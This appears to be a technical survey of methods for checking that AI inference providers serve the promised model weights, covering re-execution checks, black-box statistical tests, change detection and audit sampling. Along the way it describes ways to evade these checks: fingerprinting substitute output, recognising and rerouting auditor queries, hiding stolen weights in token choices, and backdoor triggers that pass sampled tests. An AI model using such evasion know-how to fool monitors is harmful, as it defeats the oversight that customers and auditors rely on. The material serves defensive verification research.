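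Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on four models, using 2,000 prompts and replies of 2,048 tokens. It accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a wrong one. It also caught every reply produced with three hidden instructions, one of which told the model to praise tacos. These are large changes, but the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit computation was small, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses minor deviations such as quantization.

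Ong and colleagues also describe a way to cheat. The provider generates the reply with a small model, runs the finished text through the large one, and sends the resulting fingerprints. The fingerprints are correct because the large model did process the text, even though it didn't generate any of it.

### Token-DiFR: the same random seed on both sides

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of tokens directly. Many serving programs add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so a checker with the seed can recreate the noise exactly.

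Take the earlier model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Their scores differ by about 2.2, so call them 2.2 and 0. Suppose the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no". The totals are 2.5 and 1.1, and an honest server has to answer "yes". If the log contains "no", the checker records a gap of 1.4, far more than rounding would normally explain. In general, for the checker's own choice t and the logged token t*, the gap is

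(score of t + T · noise of t) − (score of t* + T · noise of t*),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero. The checker caps very large gaps, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines, and most mismatches had only two or three plausible alternatives. The provider sends no extra data, but it has to use a known sampling procedure with a seed it can't choose.

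Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a faulty batch of tokens looks more suspicious than an honest one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table uses a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Its results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
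|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Without the limit on false positives, the AUC for 4-bit weights already exceeds 0.999 at 300 tokens, the figure Karvonen and colleagues highlight. An auditor who can't tolerate many false alarms should plan for closer to 1,000 tokens.

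The temperature change went undetected because honest runs on different GPUs varied by about as much. When the provider and checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes.

Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time when the faults are minor. A provider that used 4-bit weights for one short reply could produce exactly the reply the real model would have given, and the check would find nothing even though the binding claim was false. Token-DiFR can show that a large batch of replies did not come from the declared weights, but it can't establish the claim for each reply separately.

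Re-running logged responses also catches bugs. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the model's top two choices instead of using its scores. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, they couldn't detect this bug from the average gap, but they detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme gaps.

With greedy decoding there is no random noise, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit model, which is what the company advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for turning a conversation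 into a prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The checker therefore has to match the entire prompt before concluding from a high score that the weights are wrong. A dishonest provider could also serve the real model only for greedy requests.

If the provider won't share seeds, the checker can measure the log-probability that its copy of the model assigns to each token in the reply. Detecting faults such as quantization this way takes five to ten times as many tokens as it does with seeds. A provider can defeat this check by adjusting the substitute model's temperature until the average log-probability of its replies matches that of replies from the claimed model.

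### Activation-DiFR: compressed activations

When two runs pick the same token, Token-DiFR detects no difference at that position, even though the activations behind it may differ. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares those activations. For one token, they form a list of several thousand numbers. The provider and the checker each multiply their list by the same random matrix, which reduces it to, for example, eight numbers. The provider sends its short list, and the checker measures the distance to its own. The matrix approximately preserves distances, so this shows roughly how far apart the full lists are. The two parties have to agree on the matrix but don't need to share a sampling seed.

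On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 when false positives were limited to at most 1%. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR.

The provider can also send fingerprints for only some of the tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, the checker needed this much data per token of the reply:

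| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 on both sides | 0.31 bytes | 0.63 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 on both sides | 0.28 bytes | 0.56 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider and H200 checker | 7.25 bytes | 32 bytes |

Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't check which model generated the text. A provider could therefore save money by generating replies with a small enough substitute and running the correct model only to make the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would gain nothing, because it still has to run the correct model. I think they overstate this, because making the fingerprints takes only a single pass over the finished text, which they estimate has three to five times the throughput of generation. Using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR, as they recommend for critical applications, would catch this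 substitution.

### Detecting tampering inside a company

Rinberg and colleagues use the same comparison against an intruder who controls a company's inference servers and wants to steal the weights. Those servers send out so much text every day that the intruder could hide the weights in ordinary-looking replies, for instance by choosing between two synonyms to signal a 0 or a 1.

With a fixed seed, the intruder has little room to choose. If the checker would accept only one token at some position, that position can't carry a message. If it would accept two, it can carry one bit. In general, a reply can hide at most

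Σ log₂(number of acceptable tokens at position t)

bits without detection, summed over all positions. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves a real choice at about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens. A 1,000-token reply could then hide about 20 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and no checks, it could carry more than 16,000.

The bound they measured is less strict because their score is imperfectly calibrated and rated about 0.1% of honest tokens as extremely suspicious. They reduced the problem by also checking how highly the model ranked each token before adding noise, and treating a suspicious token as dangerous only if its rank was low. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder could then use less than 0.5% of the channel, so stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-positive rate is unclear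 because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻² and the main text as 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower.

Re-running logged responses also protects the binding claim, because an intruder who swaps the weights or rewrites answers produces tokens that the trusted copy would be unlikely to produce. But the intruder must not be able to access the checker. It doesn't need to be fast, so the company can keep it almost entirely offline or run it in a TEE. The intruder also must not know which replies the company will check. The method offers no protection if the trusted copy has a backdoor, since a model trained to leak secrets would do so in both runs.

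Cankaya objects to any tolerance because a dishonest operator can hide something in the differences a checker dismisses as rounding. Exact re-execution would remove that opportunity. It could also expose a provider that secretly added its own work to a batch, since a different batch size often changes the last digits of the results.

### Two runners and a referee

The checks so far require everyone to trust the checker. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) avoids this with refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same task to two or more independent companies, called runners. If their results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power, perhaps the client's own laptop, finds out who is wrong.

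The runners first find the earliest step where their results differ, which for a reply would be the first disputed token. Each then sends the referee a list of hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the lists disagree. Because everything before it matches, both runners started this operation with the same inputs but report different outputs. The referee carries out that operation and rejects whoever got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

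The toy layer shows how the referee would catch a substituted model. One runner reports an output with rows (2, 7) and (6, 6), and the other reports (4, 7) and (7, 6). Their input hashes match, but their weight hashes differ. The referee can reject the second runner by comparing both weight hashes with the published weight commitment, without multiplying anything.

The guarantee holds only if at least one runner is honest. If all of them use the same substitute model, their results match and no dispute arises. A provider that owned both runners through different companies could easily arrange this, so the client has to choose them independently.

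Honest runners must also get exactly the same result, or rounding differences would cause false disputes. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions across different types of GPU. It made large matrix multiplications less than 30% slower and a small Llama model about 60% slower. Two runners would therefore need a little over three times the computation of ordinary serving.

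*TAO* (2025) describes a version for runners that don't match exactly. It sets an error limit for each operation and looks for the first operation that exceeds its limit. The referee then checks that operation against a theoretical bound on rounding error. If the bound is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes using error limits based on measurements.

EigenAI, a commercial platform, re-runs a request only if someone challenges the result. Its developers describe the process in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026). The client signs a request that fixes the model, GPU type and software. The operator, which has put down a deposit, runs the request under those conditions and publishes it with the response in encrypted form. Anyone can challenge the result during a set period. A committee then decrypts the record inside TEEs, runs the request again and compares the bytes,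 and the operator loses money if they differ. As Alves and colleagues say, a single honest replica is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it takes a committee vote, and they assume that the holders of at least two thirds of the money at stake are honest.

### Access to prompts and weights

Every checker that re-runs a whole response needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Customers may not want an outside auditor to read their conversations, but a company's own checker can compare tokens automatically and show its staff only the scores. EigenAI encrypts the published record so that outsiders can't read it, but the operator that answers a prompt can still read that prompt.

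The checker also needs the weights. Karvonen and colleagues state that customers can't use their methods on a provider with closed weights. A customer of such a provider could keep signed replies and ask an auditor with access to the weights to re-run them, but would have to trust the auditor's answer.

Some designs reduce what the customer has to take on trust. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider gives the customer hashes of the values between blocks of layers. The customer later picks a block, and a TEE recomputes it with the secret weights. The customer has to trust the TEE only for this check, so the provider can serve replies on ordinary GPUs. A verifier can check Lim and Yong's sampled proofs without the weights, but they require much more computation from the provider. A customer whose provider offers none of these can only test the responses statistically.

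## Testing an endpoint from its outputs alone

Only one of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues surveyed lets a customer check for substitution without the provider's help. This black-box test compares replies from the endpoint with replies from a trusted copy of the model. A model that samples its words rarely gives the same long answer twice, so comparing individual replies reveals little. The test therefore compares two sets of replies and estimates whether the same probability distribution over possible replies could have produced both.

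### Two samples and one question

The tester starts by assuming that the endpoint and the reference model are equally likely to give any particular reply. This assumption is the null hypothesis. The tester then computes a number that grows with the difference between the two samples of replies, and flags the endpoint if chance alone would rarely produce a number that large. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an endpoint that serves the reference model, and testers commonly limit it to 5%. Power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that doesn't. If a test has low power, a pass is weak evidence that the endpoint serves the reference model, because most endpoints that don't would also pass.

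One such number is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two replies are. A simple string kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same word. Then

MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity across the two).

Suppose the reference model replies "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", and the endpoint replies "a cat sat", "a dog ran" and "a dog sat". Within each sample, the three pairs of replies have five matches in total, an average of 5/3. The nine pairs with one reply from each sample have nine matches in total, an average of 1. The MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 = 4/3.

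To see whether 4/3 is unusually large, the tester mixes the six replies and splits them into two groups of three in every possible way. Two of the ten splits give 4/3: the real one and the one that separates the cats from the dogs. Chance would produce a value this large one time in five, so the tester can't flag the endpoint at the 5% level, even though all its replies begin with a different word. With three replies on each side, no difference could reach that level, because the real split is always one of only ten, which makes 10% the lowest possible result.

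### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which made this a standard method, used larger samples. Each model continued 25 random snippets from Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens. The MMD test compared replies only with other replies to the same prompt. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in the text.) The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that matters little to most customers.

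The test could also detect fine-tuning. It flagged a copy of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after just 42 training steps on programming examples, based on what the copy wrote about Wikipedia topics.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if its replies were consistent with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed. Each test cost less than a dollar.

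All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But its replies seemed less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could explain even if the weights were the same. A failed test shows that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, and the tester has to find out why by other means.

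### Quantization, mixing and serving software

Cai and colleagues repeated the MMD test under conditions that favor a dishonest provider. For smaller models with quantized weights, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected by chance. This is far below the earlier median, probably in part because that median also covered 4-bit weights and watermarks. Other text-based methods did no better. Classifiers that can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy were only about 50% accurate at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy. Exam scores also barely differed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

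For larger models, the test worked when every reply came from the quantized copy, but it lost nearly all its power when only 20% did. This happens because the MMD is the square of the average difference from the reference. If a share q of the replies comes from a substitute, that difference shrinks to q times its full size, and the MMD shrinks to q² times. At 20% substitution, the MMD is only 4% of its full size, while the random variation in the samples is about as large as before.

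Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms. The measured distance could be large even for Together AI, a provider they consider reputable. They attribute this to differences between serving programs. In 100 queries with greedy decoding, no reply from a commercial service exactly matched the reply from a local copy of the same model. These results are part of their case for trusted hardware.

A provider can also recognise the MMD test, because it sends each prompt about ten times, which ordinary customers seldom do. The provider could then route repeated prompts to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid repetition by sending each of 100 prompts from real conversations only once. For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 replies on a local copy of the model. The local model ranks all possible next tokens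 at each position, and a reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

The tester then computes the fraction of the 100 local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply. For an honest endpoint, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the local model ranks low, so its fractions cluster near 1, and a standard test of uniformity detects this.

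Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was 39 to 64%, compared with 21 to 63% for the MMD test with the same number of requests. Hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with an average power of 86 to 90%. But for 8-bit copies of two of the models, the average power was 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

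The rank-based test is less sensitive than the MMD test to harmless formatting changes. The MMD test flagged one commercial Mistral endpoint every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The rank-based test flagged the same endpoint 19% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time.

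### API-TAIL

An honest provider may also change the replies without changing the weights, by choosing its own temperature, discouraging repeated words or adding a short system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single reference distribution with a set of legitimate ones, and flags an endpoint only if its replies fit none of them.

It uses a difference in how the two kinds of change appear. A new temperature makes all the replies somewhat more or less surprising to the reference model, whereas partial substitution adds a few replies that stand out. The tester sends 200 different prompts and runs each reply through a local copy, which gives the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score of a reply is

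z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where the expected value and the standard deviation are what the local model would produce if it had written the reply itself.

The model in the earlier example answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A reply made up of ten such answers would contain one "no" on average. A reply with exactly one has z = 0, and a reply with four has z = 3.2. An honest server with a higher temperature would give more "no" answers throughout, which would raise the scores of most replies. To correct for this, the tester finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

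Mei and colleagues set the limit for this count by simulation. They ran the real model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations, found the count that each would exceed in only 5% of tests, and took the highest. The limit was five to eight replies out of 200, depending on the model and reply length.

Mei and colleagues then tried the method on 26 honest endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%, a little above the 5% in the simulations but below the 10% they had set as acceptable. When they left penalties for repeated words out of the honest configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

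The experiments to measure the test's power mixed replies from the real model with replies from cheaper or older ones. This table shows how often the test flagged an endpoint advertised as Qwen3.8-27B that answered 10% of requests with another model. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and used fixed sampling settings, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's defaults.

| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
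|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

For Gemma, the test detected at least 89% of 10% substitutions with 200 requests. Each 200-request test cost up to 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried with short replies.

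The test failed badly in the last row of the table, catching no more than 7% of cases even when a quarter of the long replies came from the previous release on the developer's platform. The same release from another host was easy to detect, so the platform's default sampling settings probably make its replies look more typical. A provider that learned which settings have this effect could copy them.

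API-TAIL thus largely solves two of the problems that Cai and colleagues measured: loss of power under partial substitution and false alarms from different serving set-ups. It doesn't solve the third, quantization, because its set of honest configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. On short replies, it flagged endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights at most 1.3% of the time. A customer who pays for 16-bit weights would do better to compare tokens under a shared random seed, if the provider will cooperate.

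### Closed models

All these tests need replies from a trusted copy, which customers can't produce if the weights are secret. Customers who buy through a reseller can still use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others. The tester sends each prompt 50 times, counts the answers and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint.

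The test almost always gave strong evidence of a swap across all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. It cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents for four models with a range of prices. However, a small change to the system prompt can make the test flag an endpoint that serves the right model. A reseller can also easily recognise the test, because it sends five fixed prompts 50 times each.

A similar test can estimate the share of traffic a reseller diverts to a substitute model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random numbers or strings and train a classifier to flag replies that look unusual for the official model. Suppose it flags 5% of the official model's replies, 45% of a known substitute's and 17% of the reseller's. The estimated diverted share is then (17 − 5) / (45 − 5), or 30%.

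On pairs of models that a trial run had shown to be distinguishable, the method detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and kernels, but a customer who cares only about the weights would consider a difference in kernels a false alarm.

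A customer checking the developer's own endpoint has no independent reference and can only compare its current outputs with earlier ones. This comparison can reveal a change, but it can't establish that the endpoint served the right model at the start.

### Watching for changes

Change detection has become very cheap because each request needs only a token or so of output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the tester averages them separately over an earlier and a later set of requests. To judge the difference between the averages, the tester shuffles requests between the two sets, as in the example with cats and dogs.

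In laboratory tests on five small models, this method detected small changes better overall than the MMD test or an algebra exam, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending one request an hour costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test at the same sampling rate.

The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Over four months, they followed 189 endpoints and found 37 apparent changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They contacted four of the providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it regularly makes changes.

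*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the best continuation. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the weights can visibly change the output on these prompts. Suppose both tokens have a score of 5.00, so each appears half the time, and a weight change raises one score to 5.01. At a temperature of 0.001, the model divides the gap of 0.01 by 0.001, which gives 10, so it picks the higher-scoring token more than 99.99% of the time.

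To find such prompts, the tester sends random single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

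The table compares the charges for one test. The figures for the last two methods use GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What the tester compares with | Requests | API charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | Local copy | 200–250 | Under $1 |
| API-TAIL | Local copy | 200 | 0.7–16 cents |
| Test of Miao and colleagues | Developer's endpoint | 250 | 0.3–4.8 cents |
| Log-probability tracking | Endpoint's own past | 1 per hour, averaged over 24 | 0.002 cents per request |
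| Border inputs | Endpoint's own past | 15 | 0.03 cents |

At these prices, false alarms are a bigger problem than cost. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour would flag an unchanged endpoint about 438 times a year, so the log-probability study reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Raising the threshold also makes small changes harder to detect, so a test is less sensitive in continuous monitoring than in the laboratory.

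Neither method can distinguish a change of model from a change of kernel or GPU, so an alarm is best used as a reason to run a check that takes more work, such as having an auditor rerun some logged responses.

### What a pass means for the binding claim

A pass means that the endpoint's replies to the sampled prompts looked similar to the reference model's, within what the test could detect. The binding claim is about one particular response and the exact weights under the commitment C. A black-box test involves C only if the tester first checks the reference weights against it, as in a re-execution check. With a closed model, an auditor with temporary access to the committed weights could generate reference replies for customers to use later. The auditor would have to keep the prompts secret from the provider, which could otherwise recognize them and send them to the committed model.

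An endpoint can pass the test even if its model has been fine-tuned to behave differently on rare inputs. Suppose someone trains the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one prompt in 10,000. A test with 200 ordinary prompts has about a 2% chance of including it. Even then, one strange reply would be well below API-TAIL's limit. If the trigger is a secret string of random characters, no tester will send it by accident.

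Change detection may help here, because fine-tuning usually affects more than the intended behaviour. For example, fine-tuning Llama on programming examples changed how it wrote about Wikipedia topics, and border inputs often revealed even one step of training. But monitoring has to begin before the change, and a routine software update could set off the same alarm. An attacker could also train the model to keep its other outputs the same, or use LoRA, which alters the model far less per training step and was the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect from log-probabilities. Checking the weights against C would expose the altered model immediately, even if nobody knew the trigger.

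## Choosing which responses to check and how many

The evidence that best ties a response to the commitment C often takes too much computation to produce for every response, so a provider will prove or re-run only a sample. What the auditor can infer about the rest of the traffic depends on how they draw the sample. For that inference to hold, the provider must commit to each response before it learns which ones the auditor will check, and it must be unable to tell an auditor's request from a customer's.

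Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of them, or 10,000.

### The arithmetic of an audit rate

The detection formula for parts of a computation also works for whole responses. If a share s of responses is bad, k random checks catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 1% and 300 exact checks, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

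FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. Proving 300 responses therefore takes as much GPU time as serving 21,600, which adds about 2% to the day's total. Proving 1% of all responses would add 72%.

| Responses proved per day | Extra GPU time | Chance of a catch if 1% are bad | If 0.1% are bad | If 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 2.2% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
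| 3,000 | 22% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 72% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The number of requests a provider handles barely affects the chance of detection, but it does affect the percentage increase in GPU time. For the same 300 proofs, a provider with ten million requests a day would add only 0.2% to its GPU time, while one with 10,000 would have to more than triple it.

These calculations assume that the ratio of 72 holds for the requests in the example, which is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on 1,024-token requests, and Solberg notes that attention is only a small part of the work at that length. Xia and colleagues found that which part of a proof takes the most work depends on the proof system and the length of the input. Song says that proving takes 71 to 93 times as much work as reading a prompt, so the ratio could be lower for requests where the server spends most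 of its time generating text.

The example also assumes one proof per response, which requires FlashProve's looser optional setting. With the default of one proof per token, 300 replies of 200 tokens would take more than four times the day's GPU time.

If all 300 proofs succeed, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of that day's responses were bad. But each response had only a 0.03% chance of being selected, so an intruder who alters one important answer will almost certainly escape detection. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that customers could also pay to challenge a response that looks suspicious. That helps with strange answers, but customers have no reason to challenge a substitute model's answer if it looks normal.

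Modest checks may be enough to deter a provider that only wants to save money, if getting caught carries a penalty. Anchuri and colleagues argue this for their own lightweight proofs. Suppose each substitution saves one cent, so the provider gains $100 a day. With 300 checks, any penalty above about $105 makes cheating unprofitable on average. With three checks, the chance of catching the provider falls to 3%, and the penalty has to exceed about $3,400.

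### Committing before the draw

Suppose the provider keeps its own log of responses, and the auditor picks 300 of yesterday's entries, about three of which came from a cheaper model. The provider can run those prompts through the verified checkpoint, replace the logged replies with the new ones, and prove them. All 300 proofs will be valid, even though the customers who sent those prompts received different replies.

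To show that it did not change replies after learning which would be checked, the provider can hash every request and response, arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree at the end of each hour and publish the root. It then cannot change a reply without changing the root. After publication, a random value that the provider could neither predict nor influence determines which entries it must prove.

The provider could still leave the 10,000 bad responses out of the tree. Customers therefore need a signed receipt with each response, and some customers have to check that the tree contains their responses. If they check 1% of all responses, they will find about 100 of the missing ones, and the receipt for each is evidence against the provider.

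The customer can also send the commitment directly to the auditor. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes such a procedure for checking whether classifiers, such as models that decide on loans, treat groups of people equally. The customer and the provider generate random numbers r together. The customer signs the question q and r, and the provider signs q, r and its answer o. The customer then sends the auditor the hash H(q ‖ r ‖ o). Later, the auditor randomly samples the hashes, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that the certified model gave the corresponding answers.

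The customer waits about 0.23 seconds longer for an answer. The later audit takes 9.7 seconds per query, averaged over all queries, for a network with 42.5 million weights. That network is tiny by language-model standards, but the procedure works with any proof of inference, so a faster proof could replace this one.

A provider can invent customers on a public API, though Franzese and colleagues assume it can't, and the invented requests dilute the sample. If the provider adds a million requests and answers them correctly, the share of bad responses falls to 0.5%, and 300 checks catch it only 78% of the time. Invented requests can be very short, so answering them might take little computation. Drawing responses with probability proportional to their length would largely remove this advantage, because short ones would rarely be drawn. It would also help against a provider that substitutes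 another model only on the longest requests, where it saves the most. But the drawn responses would be longer on average and would take more computation to prove.

### Fairwashing and hidden auditors

The second condition fails when auditors reach the model through a different access point from customers. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for making an unfair model look fair, specifically by giving misleading explanations of its decisions. Later papers also use it for showing auditors a different model from the one customers get.

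According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023), companies meet their audit duties under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act through dedicated audit APIs. A company can connect a compliant model to the audit API and keep a different one in production. The paper proves that an auditor who sees only the audit API can't detect this, however many queries it sends, as long as the model behind that API meets the required standard. It also cites a comparison of TikTok's official API with what users saw during the 2024 European elections, which found significant differences, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These discrepancies alone don't establish that either company meant to deceive.

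Auditors can detect manipulation by comparing the API's responses with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. In an experiment on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues made 750 queries and checked 127 of them against a somewhat unreliable second source. They detected manipulation 70% of the time.

An auditor gets this second source automatically if it draws from customers' committed responses, but if it sends its own requests, they have to look like a customer's. In the example, if the provider recognises nine out of ten of the auditor's requests and answers those with the real model, only 30 of the 300 checks count, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to 26%. The chance falls to zero if the provider recognises all of them.

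Payment details, network addresses, regular timing and well-known test questions could all reveal that a user is an auditor. An auditor can work with very little access. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether a service applies the reasoning effort a customer requested, and its auditor is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read responses. The experiments covered 27 models from 11 providers and limited the chance of wrongly certifying a service to 5%.

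### Checks that miss and checks that accuse

We have assumed so far that every check gives the right answer. Suppose instead that a check flags only 60% of substituted responses and also flags 1% of honest ones. If we check 300 responses a day from an honest provider, we will get three false alarms a day on average, and at least one on 95% of days, so a single flag is no evidence of cheating.

With 300 checks, seven flags is a reasonable threshold for the auditor, because an honest provider reaches it on only about 3% of days. The cheating provider averages only 4.8 flags, about three of them false alarms, and reaches seven on about 20% of days. The errors have therefore cut the chance of catching it from 95% to 20%. The auditor would need roughly 4,000 checks to restore that chance to about 95% while keeping false accusations to at most 5% of days.

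To set the threshold, the auditor must know how often honest responses fail. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies on the provider's own figure for this rate can miss the manipulation. In the example, the cheating provider's responses fail 1.6% of the time. If the provider had persuaded the auditor that honest responses fail at that rate too, its responses would have looked honest.

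Following up flagged responses with an exact check, which could be a proof or a re-run under the same conditions as the original, works much better than a threshold alone. Repeating the noisy check wouldn't help much, because the same response will usually get the same result. Once an exact check removes the false alarms, a single confirmed flag is enough. The chance of a catch then rises to 84% with 300 first checks and to 95% with about 500.

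If the first check is a re-execution, the whole procedure also takes only about a twentieth of the GPU time that 300 proofs would. Re-executing a response takes less computation than serving it did, so 500 re-executions add at most 0.05% to the day's GPU time. They flag about eight responses, and proving those adds another 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that misses are independent. A check that catches 60% of substitutions may catch every smaller model and no 8-bit copies. Running it on more responses won't reveal the 8-bit copies, and their responses never reach the exact check because nothing flags them. So it makes sense to also send some randomly chosen, unflagged responses to the exact check.

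### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* combines committed logs, hidden auditors and a noisy check in one design.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For every request, the server runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the scores behind each decision, such as which token to choose or which expert to use. It returns a commitment to these scores with the response.
3. An auditor sends requests as a normal user. It reveals itself only after it has the response and the commitment, then demands a proof.
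4. The provider runs the full-precision model through the same decisions and proves how far its scores differ from the recorded ones.

The log stays at about 1 KB per token partly because the server can store just the top candidates for each decision. The provider can delete the entries after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

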